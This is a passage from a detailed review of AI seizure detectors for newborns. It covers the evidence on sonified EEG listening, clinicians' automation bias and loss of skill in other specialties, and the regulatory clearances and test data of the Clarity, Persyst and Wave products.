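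The results look better when disagreements among the experts are taken into account. The following counts are calculated from the paper's figures for the average number of experts who marked a seizure in each group of infants.

| Experts who marked a seizure | Infants | Infants the listeners flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All three | 40 | 38 |
| Two | 7 | 4 |
| One | 10 | 3 |
| None | 22 | 4 |

After a minute of training, the listeners missed only two in 40 infants in whom all three experts saw a seizure, which is impressive. But they also flagged four of the 22 infants in whom no expert saw a seizure. Gómez-Quintana and colleagues think listeners often reacted to any unusual sound and forgot that a seizure has to change in pitch.

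### One clinician on a night shift

Gómez-Quintana and colleagues conclude that a listener with the software does better than the software alone, and as well as experienced EEG readers. Ryan and Malhotra's review repeats the first claim as a general finding about AI and clinical input. The evidence is weaker than either paper implies, mainly because the "listener" result comes from a vote among 23 people.

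Majority voting removes many individual mistakes. If 23 people were each right 65% of the time and made their mistakes independently, the majority would be right about 93% of the time. The real benefit was probably smaller, since everyone heard the same clips and some clips would mislead most listeners. But a nurse on a night shift judges alone, so a hospital would need to know how accurate a typical single listener is.

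The paper reports that the majority was stable for 76 of the 79 recordings, meaning that one or two changed votes would not have reversed it. But a recording on which 15 clinicians said "seizure" and eight said "no seizure" would count as stable, even though a clinician picked at random from the group would miss that seizure about a third of the time.

The comparison with experts has the same problem, because it compared the majority judgment of 23 listeners with the judgments of individual experts. Replacing each expert in turn with the listeners' majority produced no statistically significant change in kappa.

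To test the software alone, the researchers reduced its output for each recording to one number, the highest one-minute average of seizure probability, and drew a ROC curve from these numbers. The listeners' result lies above the curve, but the researchers report no statistical test of the gap. With so few infants, the 95% confidence intervals are wide (about 77% to 95% for the listeners' sensitivity and 61% to 89% for their specificity), so the gap could be due to chance.

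Even if the gap is real, the listeners may have been responding to how long the software's seizure probability stayed high rather than judging the EEG. They could hear this because the software slows down every suspicious passage, which also makes clips with more suspected seizure longer. A peak score can be the same whether the probability stayed high for one minute or twenty. Someone who knew nothing about EEG could do fairly well by answering "seizure" whenever much of the clip was slow. A fairer test would compare the listeners with software that also accounts for how long the probability stayed high.

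Other features of the study probably also made the result look better. Most participants were neonatologists with at least ten years' experience, who had accepted a personal invitation and finished all 79 clips. The recordings were short and preselected, and 60% of them contained seizures. The five training clips also appear to have come from the 79 test recordings, but leaving them out would make little difference. Even if the listeners got all five right, their sensitivity on the other 74 would still be 0.89 and their specificity 0.77.

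The 0.89 also should not be compared with the 38–55% that Rennie and colleagues found with aEEG, because their figure is the average of four individual readers using one channel on a different group of babies.

No later study seems to have tested individual listeners. *Low-Power Real-Time Seizure Monitoring Using AI-Assisted Sonification of Neonatal EEG* (2025) describes a version that runs on a cheap microcontroller during the recording, and cites the earlier survey for its claim that the sound improves detection.

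### How listeners inherited the software's misses

The five infants whom the listeners missed had an average software score of 0.23, compared with 0.79 for the 42 they found. If you picked one infant from each group at random, the one they found would have the higher score 98% of the time. The missed seizures were also much weaker (19 microvolts on average, against 68), while seizure length mattered less.

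The playback speed shows how this could happen. During development, the researchers tried playing suspected seizures at 20 to 60 times real speed, so a one-minute seizure would last one to three seconds. At the average speed for the whole dataset, about 720 times real speed, a minute of EEG lasts less than a tenth of a second. A seizure with a low score therefore goes by too fast for even an attentive listener to hear its pitch fall, and it is also played more quietly.

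Over-trust usually involves believing an output, as when a nurse sees a green light, assumes that it is right and stops looking. She could also doubt the light and ask for an EEG because the baby's legs are making cycling movements. The clinicians in the Cork survey never saw a score or a colour, so they had nothing to accept or reject. They judged the sound for themselves, but the software had already determined how much of each passage they would hear, so they could have repeated its errors even if they were entirely sceptical of AI.

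Weak seizures are hard to detect by any method, so the listeners might have missed some of these five at a constant speed too. The survey results are not enough to separate the two explanations, but researchers could test them by playing the same seizures to different listeners at high and low speeds, regardless of the software's score.

The listeners' false alarms followed the software less closely. The seven infants they wrongly flagged had an average score of 0.53, against 0.29 for the 25 they correctly cleared, and the two groups' scores overlapped more. This suggests that people used their own judgement mostly on recordings without seizures, where they could hear that a suspicious passage did not sound like a seizure. If so, this kind of display may help a clinician dismiss false alarms but do little to help them catch seizures the software missed. Similarly, staff in the ANSeR trial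 seem to have ignored or dismissed many false alarms but missed both babies with seizures for whom the alarm never sounded.

The workflow that Gómez-Quintana and colleagues propose would increase the dependence. The detector would run continuously, and when it raised an alarm, staff would play the sound to decide whether to call for a full EEG review. Without an alarm, they would have no reason to listen. As a possible safeguard, staff could also play a few randomly chosen minutes slowly, whatever their score. This would catch frequent seizures that the software had missed, though probably not a single short one.

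Listeners reported only whether a recording contained a seizure, not how many seizures there were or how long they lasted. A nurse therefore cannot use the sound to judge whether a drug is reducing the baby's seizure burden.

### The comparison nobody has made

No published study appears to have randomly assigned clinicians to judge newborn seizures from a traffic light, a yes/no result, a trend or the raw EEG. Temko and colleagues came closest by showing their displays in random order, but their five participants were doctors with EEG experience, and none of the displays was a traffic light. The ANSeR trial by Pavel and colleagues randomised babies rather than clinicians, and every team that used the software had the same display.

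*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, 2025) reports a sleep medicine study that is a partial model for newborn EEG studies. Eight practitioners marked brief awakenings in overnight recordings unaided, with AI that gave only its answer, and with AI that also showed its reasoning. The study also varied when they received the AI's help. They did best when they used the AI that showed its reasoning as a targeted quality check. The reference answers followed the same clinical standard used to train the AI, which favours the AI. A newborn study should therefore take its reference answers from experts who had no part in training the detector.

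A study comparing seizure-detection displays for newborns would need nurses and junior doctors from units that have no EEG reader. The same software, at the same threshold, should produce the light, the yes/no result and the trend, so that only the display differs. A fourth display would show only the raw EEG, with no detector. Each clinician would use all four displays but see each recording only once, on a display chosen at random. This would avoid a possible problem in the survey by Temko and colleagues, where each doctor judged the same hour of EEG four times and might have remembered it.

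Studies should also ask staff what they would do next, such as keep watching, fix an electrode, ask for an EEG review or give phenobarbital, not just whether there is a seizure. A display that leads staff to call for help too often is much safer than one that leads them to give drugs too often, even if both produce the same number of wrong answers.

Most importantly, the recordings must include the software's mistakes. They should cover breathing artefact with a very high score, a weak seizure that leaves the light green, and a loose electrode. The researchers should then report separately what people did when the software was right and when it was wrong. More detail might not always help. In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an experiment on breast cancer decisions, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) found that high confidence scores led clinicians to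 rely too much on the AI. A trend that climbs to 0.9 during breathing artefact might persuade a nurse more than a plain red light would.

The mistakes would have to be fairly rare, or participants would quickly learn to distrust the software. If each clinician judged 80 recordings, including one false alarm and one missed seizure for each of the four displays, the software would be wrong on only eight. A study would need about 80 independent judgements per display to have a good chance of detecting a difference between, for example, 80% of clinicians acting on a false alarm with one display and 60% with another. A hundred clinicians would provide enough, as long as the false alarms came from many different babies. That is about four times as many participants as in the largest listening survey, but the study would need no new patients, and the Helsinki recordings are already public.

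## Over-trust and loss of skill in studies of other specialties

No published study appears to have deliberately shown newborn unit staff a wrong detector output, or measured their skills before and after a detector was introduced. The nearest evidence comes from radiology, hospital medicine and colonoscopy, where researchers have given clinicians wrong advice on purpose or observed how they worked without software they had grown used to. These findings apply only partly to a nurse who sees just a coloured light, because in almost all of the studies the clinicians could look at the X-ray or the bowel wall themselves.

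Over-trust, which most of these studies call automation bias, takes two forms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, research in aviation and task monitoring found that people act on incorrect advice from automated systems and overlook problems the systems fail to flag. On a newborn unit, a doctor might give phenobarbital because breathing artefact turned the light red, or a nurse might drop a plan to ask for an EEG review because the light stayed green through a weak seizure.

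### Three experiments with wrong advice

In the best-known experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion for breast cancer. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade that the radiologists believed was from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the rest. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

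| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the advice was right | Correct grades when the advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These gaps exaggerate the harm from wrong advice. The radiologists always had a suggested grade, so each gap also includes the help they got from correct suggestions. Comparing the groups is more informative. When the suggested grade was too high, the equivalent of a false alarm, it biased the inexperienced radiologists' grades about three times as strongly as those of the very experienced.

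*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated and 12 errors in 40 is a high rate. But that rate is not especially high for a seizure detector's red light, since more than half of the recordings that Ceribell's Clarity flagged contained less seizure than the alert implied.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, included the comparison that the mammography experiment lacked. They gave nine written cases of acute respiratory failure to each of 259 hospital clinicians in nine US states. Pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease can cause this condition, alone or together, and each has its own drug treatment. The clinicians judged the first three cases without AI and the other six with a real AI model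 that scored each disease. Three of those six cases were chosen because at least one score was likely to mislead. About half the clinicians saw every score. For the others, the software hid the misleading scores and showed a message that the model "defers to you".

| Decisions where the AI was likely to mislead | No AI | Advice shown | Advice hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
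| Treated a disease the patient did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Left a disease untreated | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Wrong advice increased both kinds of error and seemed to have a larger effect on people with less training. Accuracy fell by 18 percentage points among the 66 nurse practitioners and physician assistants and by 10 points among the 191 physicians, although Jabbour and colleagues had too few participants to test that difference formally. Everyone judged the cases without AI first, so practice or tiredness may have slightly affected the comparison.

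Of the three experiments, this one probably applies best to a newborn unit, because the participants included nurses with advanced training and had to decide whether to give a drug. But they were judging adult cases on paper, and they had a chest X-ray and blood results to compare with the score.

The most recent experiment, *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), tested ten readers from the NHS Breast Screening Programme who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read the same 60 cases twice, first alone and then six weeks later with a commercial AI product that marks suspicious areas and scores each one. The researchers picked the cases so that the AI missed the cancer in 14 and wrongly flagged 14 women without cancer.

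Working alone, the typical reader found 10 of the 14 cancers that the AI missed (71%), but with the AI found only five or six (39%). Eye-tracking showed that readers' gaze settled on slightly fewer points per second in these cases, 0.44 against 0.47. That fits a less careful search, but the change is small compared with the drop in cancers found.

False flags had the opposite effect. The readers correctly cleared 39% of the wrongly flagged women with the AI and 21% without it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the AI marked areas with scores of only 10% and 35%. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked it without the AI, and two did so with it. The low scores may have reassured the readers, which a plain red light could not do.

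The researchers advise developers to set thresholds that minimise missed cancers, because readers may dismiss false flags. That advice relies on a reader who can examine the mammogram. On a unit where nobody reads EEG, a lower threshold would miss fewer seizures but cause more false alarms, which staff could not rule out by checking the EEG.

### How far a nurse is from these readers

Smaller studies also found that wrong advice does more harm to people with less experience. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, incorrect feedback lowered accuracy by 9.6% among radiography students and by 4.3% among qualified radiographers. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* used an index on which values above 1 mean that the AI misled people towards a wrong diagnosis. Medical students scored 1.4, and doctors with at least 11 years' experience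 scored 0.9. Correct advice also helps beginners most. In a Taiwanese study cited in *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection*, the most junior readers gained the most from AI.

A nurse with no EEG training has less relevant knowledge than anyone in these studies, since even a radiography student has learned something about X-rays. If the trend continues, such a nurse would gain more from correct outputs and lose more from wrong ones than the participants did, but nobody has tested this.

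Other research suggests that over-trust is less common than the mammography results imply. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine user studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine had recruited online workers for tasks they had no knowledge of or stake in, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker in studies where experts did tasks close to their usual work. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment in pathology, found clear automation bias in only about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make the bias more frequent, though there may have been too few cases to tell. It did seem to make people follow a wrong answer more closely.

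Newborn unit staff care about the outcome, as the experts in that survey did, but like the online workers they lack the knowledge to judge the evidence behind the advice. Their motivation may lead them to ask for help more often, but it will not enable them to recognise when the baby's breathing has triggered a red light.

Staff may also distrust the software. For *When AI Meets Expertise* (2026), Barkun, Von Renteln and colleagues interviewed 13 Canadian doctors who had used AI to find polyps, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. Those early in their careers often responded to every alert. Most of those late in their careers had switched the software off because they found the false alarms distracting and doubted that it found anything important. With so few interviews, this difference between career stages is only a rough pattern. But a newborn unit could have both problems at once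 if a junior doctor treats the baby whenever the light turns red and a senior nurse no longer looks at the light.

The experiments represent false flags more realistically than misses. The AI was wrong in 28 of the 60 mammography cases, so the readers had many chances to notice its mistakes. A seizure detector's green light is wrong only a tiny share of the time. A nurse could work for months without learning of a missed seizure, and would then find it very hard to doubt a green light.

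### When following the software is the better choice

Relying on software is a mistake only if the alternative is better. The strongest case for relying on it comes from research on older patients' EEG, where several groups have compared AI with trained readers. *Assessing the performance of artificial intelligence in detecting electrographic status epilepticus* examined prolonged seizures recorded with a reduced set of electrodes, and experts often disagreed about these recordings. It argues that a well-validated algorithm will match the experts' majority view more closely than a clinician with little EEG training would.

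*Rewiring the brain*, a review of AI in epilepsy, reports results for SCORE-AI, a network built from 30,493 routine EEGs. In a test on recordings from several centres, its specificity was 90%, compared with 73.3% for the consensus of three experts. Its sensitivity was 86.7%, compared with 93.3% for the experts. The software therefore missed about 13% of the abnormal recordings and the experts about 7%, although the review calls the sensitivities comparable.

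In both cases the software worked alone. The results suggest that its advice could be useful, but they do not show what a doctor with little EEG training would do with it. They also do not transfer directly to newborns, whose EEG looks quite different.

Mammography studies provide more direct evidence that AI advice helps people. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read mammograms from 150 women, half of whom had cancer, and were more accurate with AI than without it. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane describes another study in which AI raised general radiologists' cancer detection towards that of breast specialists. The small survey by Temko and colleagues had a similar result for newborn EEG.

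A person who overrules good software without any useful extra information will, on average, make the results worse. Suppose a detector gives the right answer for 90 of 100 recordings, and a nurse overrules it on 20 of them chosen roughly at random. On average, she corrects two errors and creates 18 new ones, so 74 answers are right instead of 90. She could do better than random if she had information the software lacked, such as that someone was patting the baby. But Murray and colleagues showed how unreliable it is to judge seizures from a baby's movements.

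Training nurses simply to distrust a detector could therefore do harm. Limiting what they do with its output would be safer. They could call someone who can read the EEG when the light is red, but a red light alone would not be enough reason to give a drug. If the baby's condition already justified a review, the review would go ahead even if the light was green.

### Remedies for over-trust

One proposed remedy is to hide outputs that are likely to be wrong. The table from Jabbour and colleagues shows that this removed the extra unneeded treatment but not the extra untreated disease. Clinicians seem to have taken a missing score as a sign that the disease was absent, even though they had to tick a box confirming that it was not. The experiment also tested hiding under ideal conditions, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to decide which scores to hide, which no real system could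 do.

On a seizure display, a grey light for "no reliable signal" is better than a green one, but a tired nurse might still read grey as an all-clear. The display would probably be safer if it also showed what to do, such as "check electrode F4" or "call for EEG review".

Explanations have had mixed results. In the radiography study, heatmaps showing which part of the image had influenced the AI made people more likely to be unsure of their diagnosis. Pesapane warns that such a map shows where the software found something, not why, and can make a wrong answer more convincing. The sleep study by Kraft was more encouraging, but its participants knew how to read the recordings, and highlighting a stretch of EEG is little help to someone who cannot tell a seizure from interference caused by the pulse.

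Confidence scores can also backfire, as they did in the breast cancer experiment by Rezaeian and colleagues. In seizure detectors, the score is also often not a true probability.

People's confidence is also a poor safeguard against AI errors. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, participants reached the right diagnosis 62.5% of the time when the AI was right and 40.0% when it was wrong. They tended to feel more confident with the AI than without it, though the difference could be due to chance (p = .058), and their confidence was not related to whether the AI was correct.

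Pesapane calls forming a judgement before looking at the AI's answer the easiest protection available. The advice is sensible, but there is little evidence for it here. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, participants reviewed each case before they saw the scores, and wrong scores still misled them. They did not have to commit to an answer first, though doing so might have helped more. Committing early can also anchor people to their first answer and lead them to reject good advice. In the radiography study, qualified staff trusted the AI less than students did, and the researchers suggest that this lower trust may have anchored them to their first decision.

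This remedy fails when the user cannot read the EEG. A nurse who cannot read it would have to base her first opinion on watching the baby. Most newborn seizures have no visible signs, so she would usually decide that nothing was happening. If she then held to that view, she would dismiss correct alarms. She can still usefully assess beforehand how likely the baby is to have seizures and whether the recording is sound.

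Experience with AI may help. Among clinicians who had used decision support before, hiding the doubtful scores fully restored accuracy, and the share of untreated disease rose by only 2 percentage points, compared with 13 among first-time users. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, so experience with AI may not be the reason.

Making outputs easier to check looks more practical. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra effort. For a nurse at night, checking a red light may mean finding a phone number and waking a consultant. If an EEG reader is on duty, a button that sends them the last ten minutes of EEG would remove most of that effort.

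### Colonoscopists without their software

Most of the evidence on lost skill comes from colonoscopy, where doctors inspect the bowel with a camera and remove adenomas, polyps that can turn into cancer. Many hospitals use AI that draws a box around possible polyps on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

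In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced AI in late 2021 for a trial in which it was on some days and off others. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced and the three months after, leaving out the first 100 examinations at each centre while the doctors got used to it. The detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

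Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall, but something other than AI may have changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, which lowers the expected rate, and more of them were men, which raises it. The researchers adjusted for both and still found a fall. They could not fully adjust for the reason for the examination, which was unknown in 37% of cases, or for how long the doctors spent looking, which they had no record of.

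Another result also suggests a change in the patients or the working conditions. The doctors' adenoma detection rate with AI was 25.3%, below the 28.4% they had achieved before they ever used it, although AI raises detection by about eight percentage points in pooled trials. Either the doctors had become worse even with help, or the later patients had fewer adenomas to find.

The fall was also uneven. Five of the 19 doctors were women, and their rate dropped from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the men's dropped from 25.2% to 22.4%. The five women accounted for about two-thirds of the overall fall. Their starting rate was unusually high, and such rates tend to fall back even without any outside cause. The average number of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, did not change.

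In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, also saw several reasons for caution about blaming AI alone. In a letter published under the study's own title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the fall but disputed its meaning, calling it "skill reallocation", in which doctors practise a task less once a tool does it reliably and focus on other things. In their view, this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills staff need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend regular practice with the AI off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

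Levartovsky and Kopylov were more worried about trainees, who might learn to watch for the software's boxes instead of searching the bowel. In their reply, the original researchers described their work as "hypothesis-generating" and asked for trials to test whether the effect is real.

### Later studies point the other way

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors before AI was introduced, while they used it and after it was removed, across a total of 5,013 colonoscopies (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). Yuichi Mori also worked on the Polish study. The Norwegian measure was the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm, so the two countries' rates are not directly comparable.

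| | Before AI | With AI | Without AI after exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegian doctors neither gained from the AI nor got worse after losing it, although the confidence interval for the change after removal includes a fall to roughly 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The less experienced doctors found more polyps while they had the AI. Their rate afterwards was higher than at the start, but almost all of that improvement disappeared when the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. The three doctors with the lowest starting rates performed only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase, which raised the group's overall rate.

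The designs may explain some of the difference. The Polish doctors had AI on some days and not on others, and they may have searched less hard on the days without it because they had come to rely on it. The Norwegian doctors knew in the last phase that they no longer had AI. The Polish result may therefore reflect a reversible lapse of attention rather than a loss of skill.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues) analysed 4,712 examinations over three years at a Japanese hospital with AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. Detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with high detection rates improved even in those rooms, while those who started with low rates stayed the same. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this reassuring but notes that the study covered a single hospital and no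 beginners, and that some of the researchers had developed the AI. It also wrongly states that the fall in the Polish study was greatest among less experienced doctors, when every doctor in that study was experienced.

A critical letter, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that the Japanese doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the rooms without AI. It suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. That harm would come from using the AI rather than from losing it, but it illustrates how a stable detection rate can hide a change in what people find.

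Experts may lose skill, but these studies do not prove it. In the worst result, one measure fell by about a fifth over a few months, but the experts kept most of their ability.

### Trainees and expert cover

A newborn unit could lose EEG skill if its experts got worse at reading EEG, its trainees never learned, or its managers stopped paying for expert cover. Colonoscopy studies have mostly examined the first of these, which matters least for nurses and doctors who never learned to read EEG. Neonatologists who read aEEG could still lose skill, although few of them felt very confident to begin with.

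For trainees, the best evidence comes from outside medicine. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards on what they had learned, the AI group scored 50% on average and the other group 67%. The AI group did worst on questions that asked them to find errors, a skill clinicians also need when they use a detector. The trial tested learning from one task, and writing code is very different from reading an EEG trace, so it supports the general concern about loss of skill more than any estimate of the size of the effect.

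Software can also hide a lack of skill. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, reports on more than 334,000 colonoscopies at US veterans' hospitals. Adenoma detection rose from 50.7% to 54.9% after AI was introduced and barely changed at hospitals without it. An accompanying editorial warned that AI could become a crutch for trainees, hiding poor skills until it is removed. On a newborn unit, a junior doctor who responds promptly to every alarm could look competent for years. The weakness would show only when the detector failed or missed a seizure, and perhaps nobody would notice it even then.

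No study here measured whether hospitals cut expert cover after buying a detector, but they could be tempted to, because EEG readers are expensive and a device that sounds an alarm at any hour looks like a substitute. Hospitals could also cite the ANSeR trial's weekend result, though it is weak evidence, to justify leaving weekends to the software. *The future of epilepsy care in the United Kingdom* proposes a better model, in which AI screens EEGs first and passes selected cases to trained experts, saving their time without replacing them.

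Losing expert EEG cover would do more damage than a modest decline in an expert's skill. The unit would lose the person who dismisses false alarms, can test whether the detection threshold suits its babies, and teaches other staff. No one else could find the seizures the detector misses, so these would be absent from the unit's records and the software would appear to be working well. Rebuilding the service would also be harder than refreshing one doctor's skills, because it means hiring and training people who are already scarce.

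Some doctors think fears of lost skill fade as technology improves. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Tanner (2026) quotes Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who once worried that colleagues trained in keyhole surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, Chehade says, surgeons can handle many of those complications without opening the abdomen. The same could happen with seizure detectors if they become good enough, but in the trial of ANSeR the alarm never sounded for two of the babies with seizures. A unit that gives up its experts now would be relying on improvements that have not yet been made.

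### Could a detector teach?

A detector could also help more staff learn to read EEG. Most nurses and junior doctors rarely see a newborn seizure on EEG, and when they do, there is often nobody to point it out. A detector that marks each suspected seizure on the trace gives them examples with immediate feedback at the cot side, many times a year. The Japanese doctors who improved even in rooms without AI may have learned this way.

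The results for beginners are less promising. The less experienced Norwegian doctors did better only while the AI was running, and the Japanese doctors with low detection rates did not improve at working without it. Using the software does not seem to be enough on its own to build skill, at least in the people who most need to learn.

The feedback also has to be correct. A learner who treats every red marker as a seizure will learn to mistake breathing artefact for seizures. They will see few examples of weak or short seizures, because the detector tends not to mark them, so they could end up missing the same seizures as the software. A traffic-light display without the EEG trace teaches nothing about EEG, because the learner can't see the pattern that produced the colour.

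A unit could avoid most of these problems by having staff practise on recorded EEG. Staff would first mark a short trace themselves, then see the detector's marking, and then an expert's. The recordings would include seizures that the detector missed and artefacts that it flagged, so that staff learned where it tends to go wrong. For colonoscopy, Barkun and colleagues and others suggest practice sessions without AI. Switching off a detector on a ward where nobody reads EEG could leave a baby's seizures unnoticed, and practising on recordings avoids that risk.

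Staff could judge forty stored traces without help before the detector arrives and again six months later, which would show whether they were learning from it. An expert would have to mark the traces only once.

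## What regulators have cleared and who is meant to read the output

Ceribell's Clarity and the newborn detector in Persyst 15 are both cleared in the United States to help people who can assess an EEG trace, so staff who learned to read EEG would be closer to the intended users. CergenX's Wave, which can now be sold in Europe, is for staff without that skill, but it checks a ten-minute recording for abnormal brain activity and does not monitor a baby for seizures.

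| | Clarity | Persyst 15 newborn detector | Wave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | US clearance, November 2025 | US clearances, December 2022 and October 2025 | CE mark, announced September 2026 |
| Babies | From 25 weeks (counted from the mother's last period) to one year old | 36 to 44 weeks, and less than two weeks old | Newborns at risk of encephalopathy |
| Electrodes | Nine | Three or more | Four |
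| Output | Marks on the EEG, seizure burden, alerts | Marks on the EEG, probability trend, alerts | Abnormal activity present or absent |
| Intended user | Practitioner assessing the EEG | Practitioner assessing the EEG | Staff without EEG expertise |

### Cleared to help someone read the EEG

Both American products went through the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 510(k) process, which requires a company to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. For Clarity, that device was Ceribell's own detector for patients aged one and over.

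The clearance letter and summary from the FDA (2025) describe software that marks previously recorded sections of EEG to "assist qualified clinical practitioners in the assessment of EEG traces". It also notifies users when seizures fill at least 10%, 50% or 90% of the previous five minutes. These notifications can arrive several minutes after a seizure begins. They give no diagnosis and cannot replace "real time monitoring of the underlying EEG by a trained expert".

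Persyst's clearance, also from the FDA (2025), has almost the same wording on the user, the delay and the trained expert. It allows the detector to run on as few as three electrodes, with a warning that this setup will miss more seizures. The newborn detector is older than this clearance, since it appears in Innolitics' *K222002 · Persyst Development Corporation*, a copy of the 2022 decision.

The FDA defines neither "qualified clinical practitioner" nor "trained expert" in these documents. A neonatologist who cannot read a full EEG is certainly a qualified doctor, but software can hardly assist her in assessing a trace she cannot read. The FDA's definition of the whole product category in *TPLC*, its database that follows devices through their time on the market, is clearer: "All output subject to verification by qualified user".

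The same companies' adult products suggest that these limits are more than standard legal caution. Ceribell and Persyst each have software cleared "for the diagnosis of Electrographic Status Epilepticus" in patients aged 18 and over. It is cleared as an aid to deciding on treatment, though the result is only one input to the clinician's decision. The FDA has therefore accepted a diagnostic claim for prolonged seizures in adults. Neither company has one for newborns, but the records do not show whether either asked for one.

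### The test data behind the clearances

Ceribell tested Clarity on recordings from 713 patients that it had not used to train the software. Three paediatric neurologists marked the seizures without seeing Clarity's output, and at least two had to agree on each seizure. Ceribell's summary for the FDA gives results by age, which differ in ways the overall figures do not show. The table covers episodes in which seizures took up at least a tenth of the time, the threshold for the lowest alert level.

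| Age, from the mother's last period | Patients | Episodes detected | False alerts per hour | One false alert about every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25–36 weeks | 155 | 67 of 76 (88%) | 0.357 | 3 hours |
| 37–44 weeks | 321 | 155 of 171 (91%) | 0.153 | 6.5 hours |
| Over 44 weeks | 237 | 53 of 54 (98%) | 0.219 | 4.5 hours |

False alerts were more than twice as common in preterm babies as in term newborns, and a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Monitoring five preterm babies at once would produce about 43 false alerts a day at this setting.

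At each alert level, Ceribell had to show that the confidence interval for detection stayed above 70% and the interval for false alerts stayed below 0.446 per hour. Clarity met both criteria for the whole group. For preterm babies alone, it would have failed at all three levels, once because of false alerts (the interval reached 0.458) and twice because of detection. This is partly because the numbers were small. The preterm group had only eight episodes of almost continuous seizure, of which Clarity detected six. Ceribell's summary calls the variation between groups acceptable, and the FDA cleared the software for all three age groups. A unit that cares mainly for preterm babies should still plan around the preterm figures.

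All these results compare software with experts. Ceribell also ran usability tests to an international standard, but the summary does not include the results, so it provides no evidence on whether a nurse responds correctly to an alert.

The software may also change after a hospital buys it. The FDA approved a plan that lets Ceribell retrain Clarity and release the new version without another clearance if the new version passes the same criteria on an independent set of recordings. Ceribell has to notify customers and update the manual. A hospital that has measured its own false alert rate would need to measure it again after an update.

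Persyst's public file contains no test results. 510k Database, an independent site that copies FDA records, lists the 2025 submission with a "Statement" instead of a "Summary". A company that files a statement promises to supply its safety and effectiveness information to anyone who asks, but does not have to publish it. Persyst's *New Neonatal Seizure Detection* describes the detector as "non-inferior" to a panel of three physicians but does not give the figures or the margin. In the independent comparison by Keene and colleagues, the detector missed about two-fifths of the seizures in the median infant.

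### Wave's ten-minute test

CergenX grew out of the same Cork research centre as ANSeR. University College Cork's *CergenX achieves CE Mark for pioneering AI technology* (2026) announced on 1 September that CergenX's Wave had been certified under the EU's medical device regulation, so the company can sell it across the European market. Staff attach four electrodes and record for ten minutes, and a tablet shows the result in as little as 30 seconds.

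According to the INFANT Research Centre's *The WAVE Project*, Wave gives a binary result: abnormal EEG activity is either present or absent. The centre considers Wave particularly valuable in units that have no continuous EEG or aEEG and nobody to interpret them. Its main use is with babies who may have encephalopathy, a general disturbance of brain function that often follows a lack of oxygen. Cooling, the main treatment for some of these babies, works best when started within six hours of birth. A quick result could help a small hospital decide in time whether to transfer a baby.

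This is a reasonable use of a simple output, but a nurse could easily misread it. An "abnormal" result does not mean that the baby is having a seizure, so it is no reason to give phenobarbital, and a "normal" result does not rule out seizures. If a baby has a two-minute seizure every two hours, a ten-minute recording started at a random moment would overlap with one only about 10% of the time. Seizures also often start after the test. In the 70-infant validation of ANSeR, babies with seizures typically had their first at 19 hours, long after a test meant to inform a decision on cooling.

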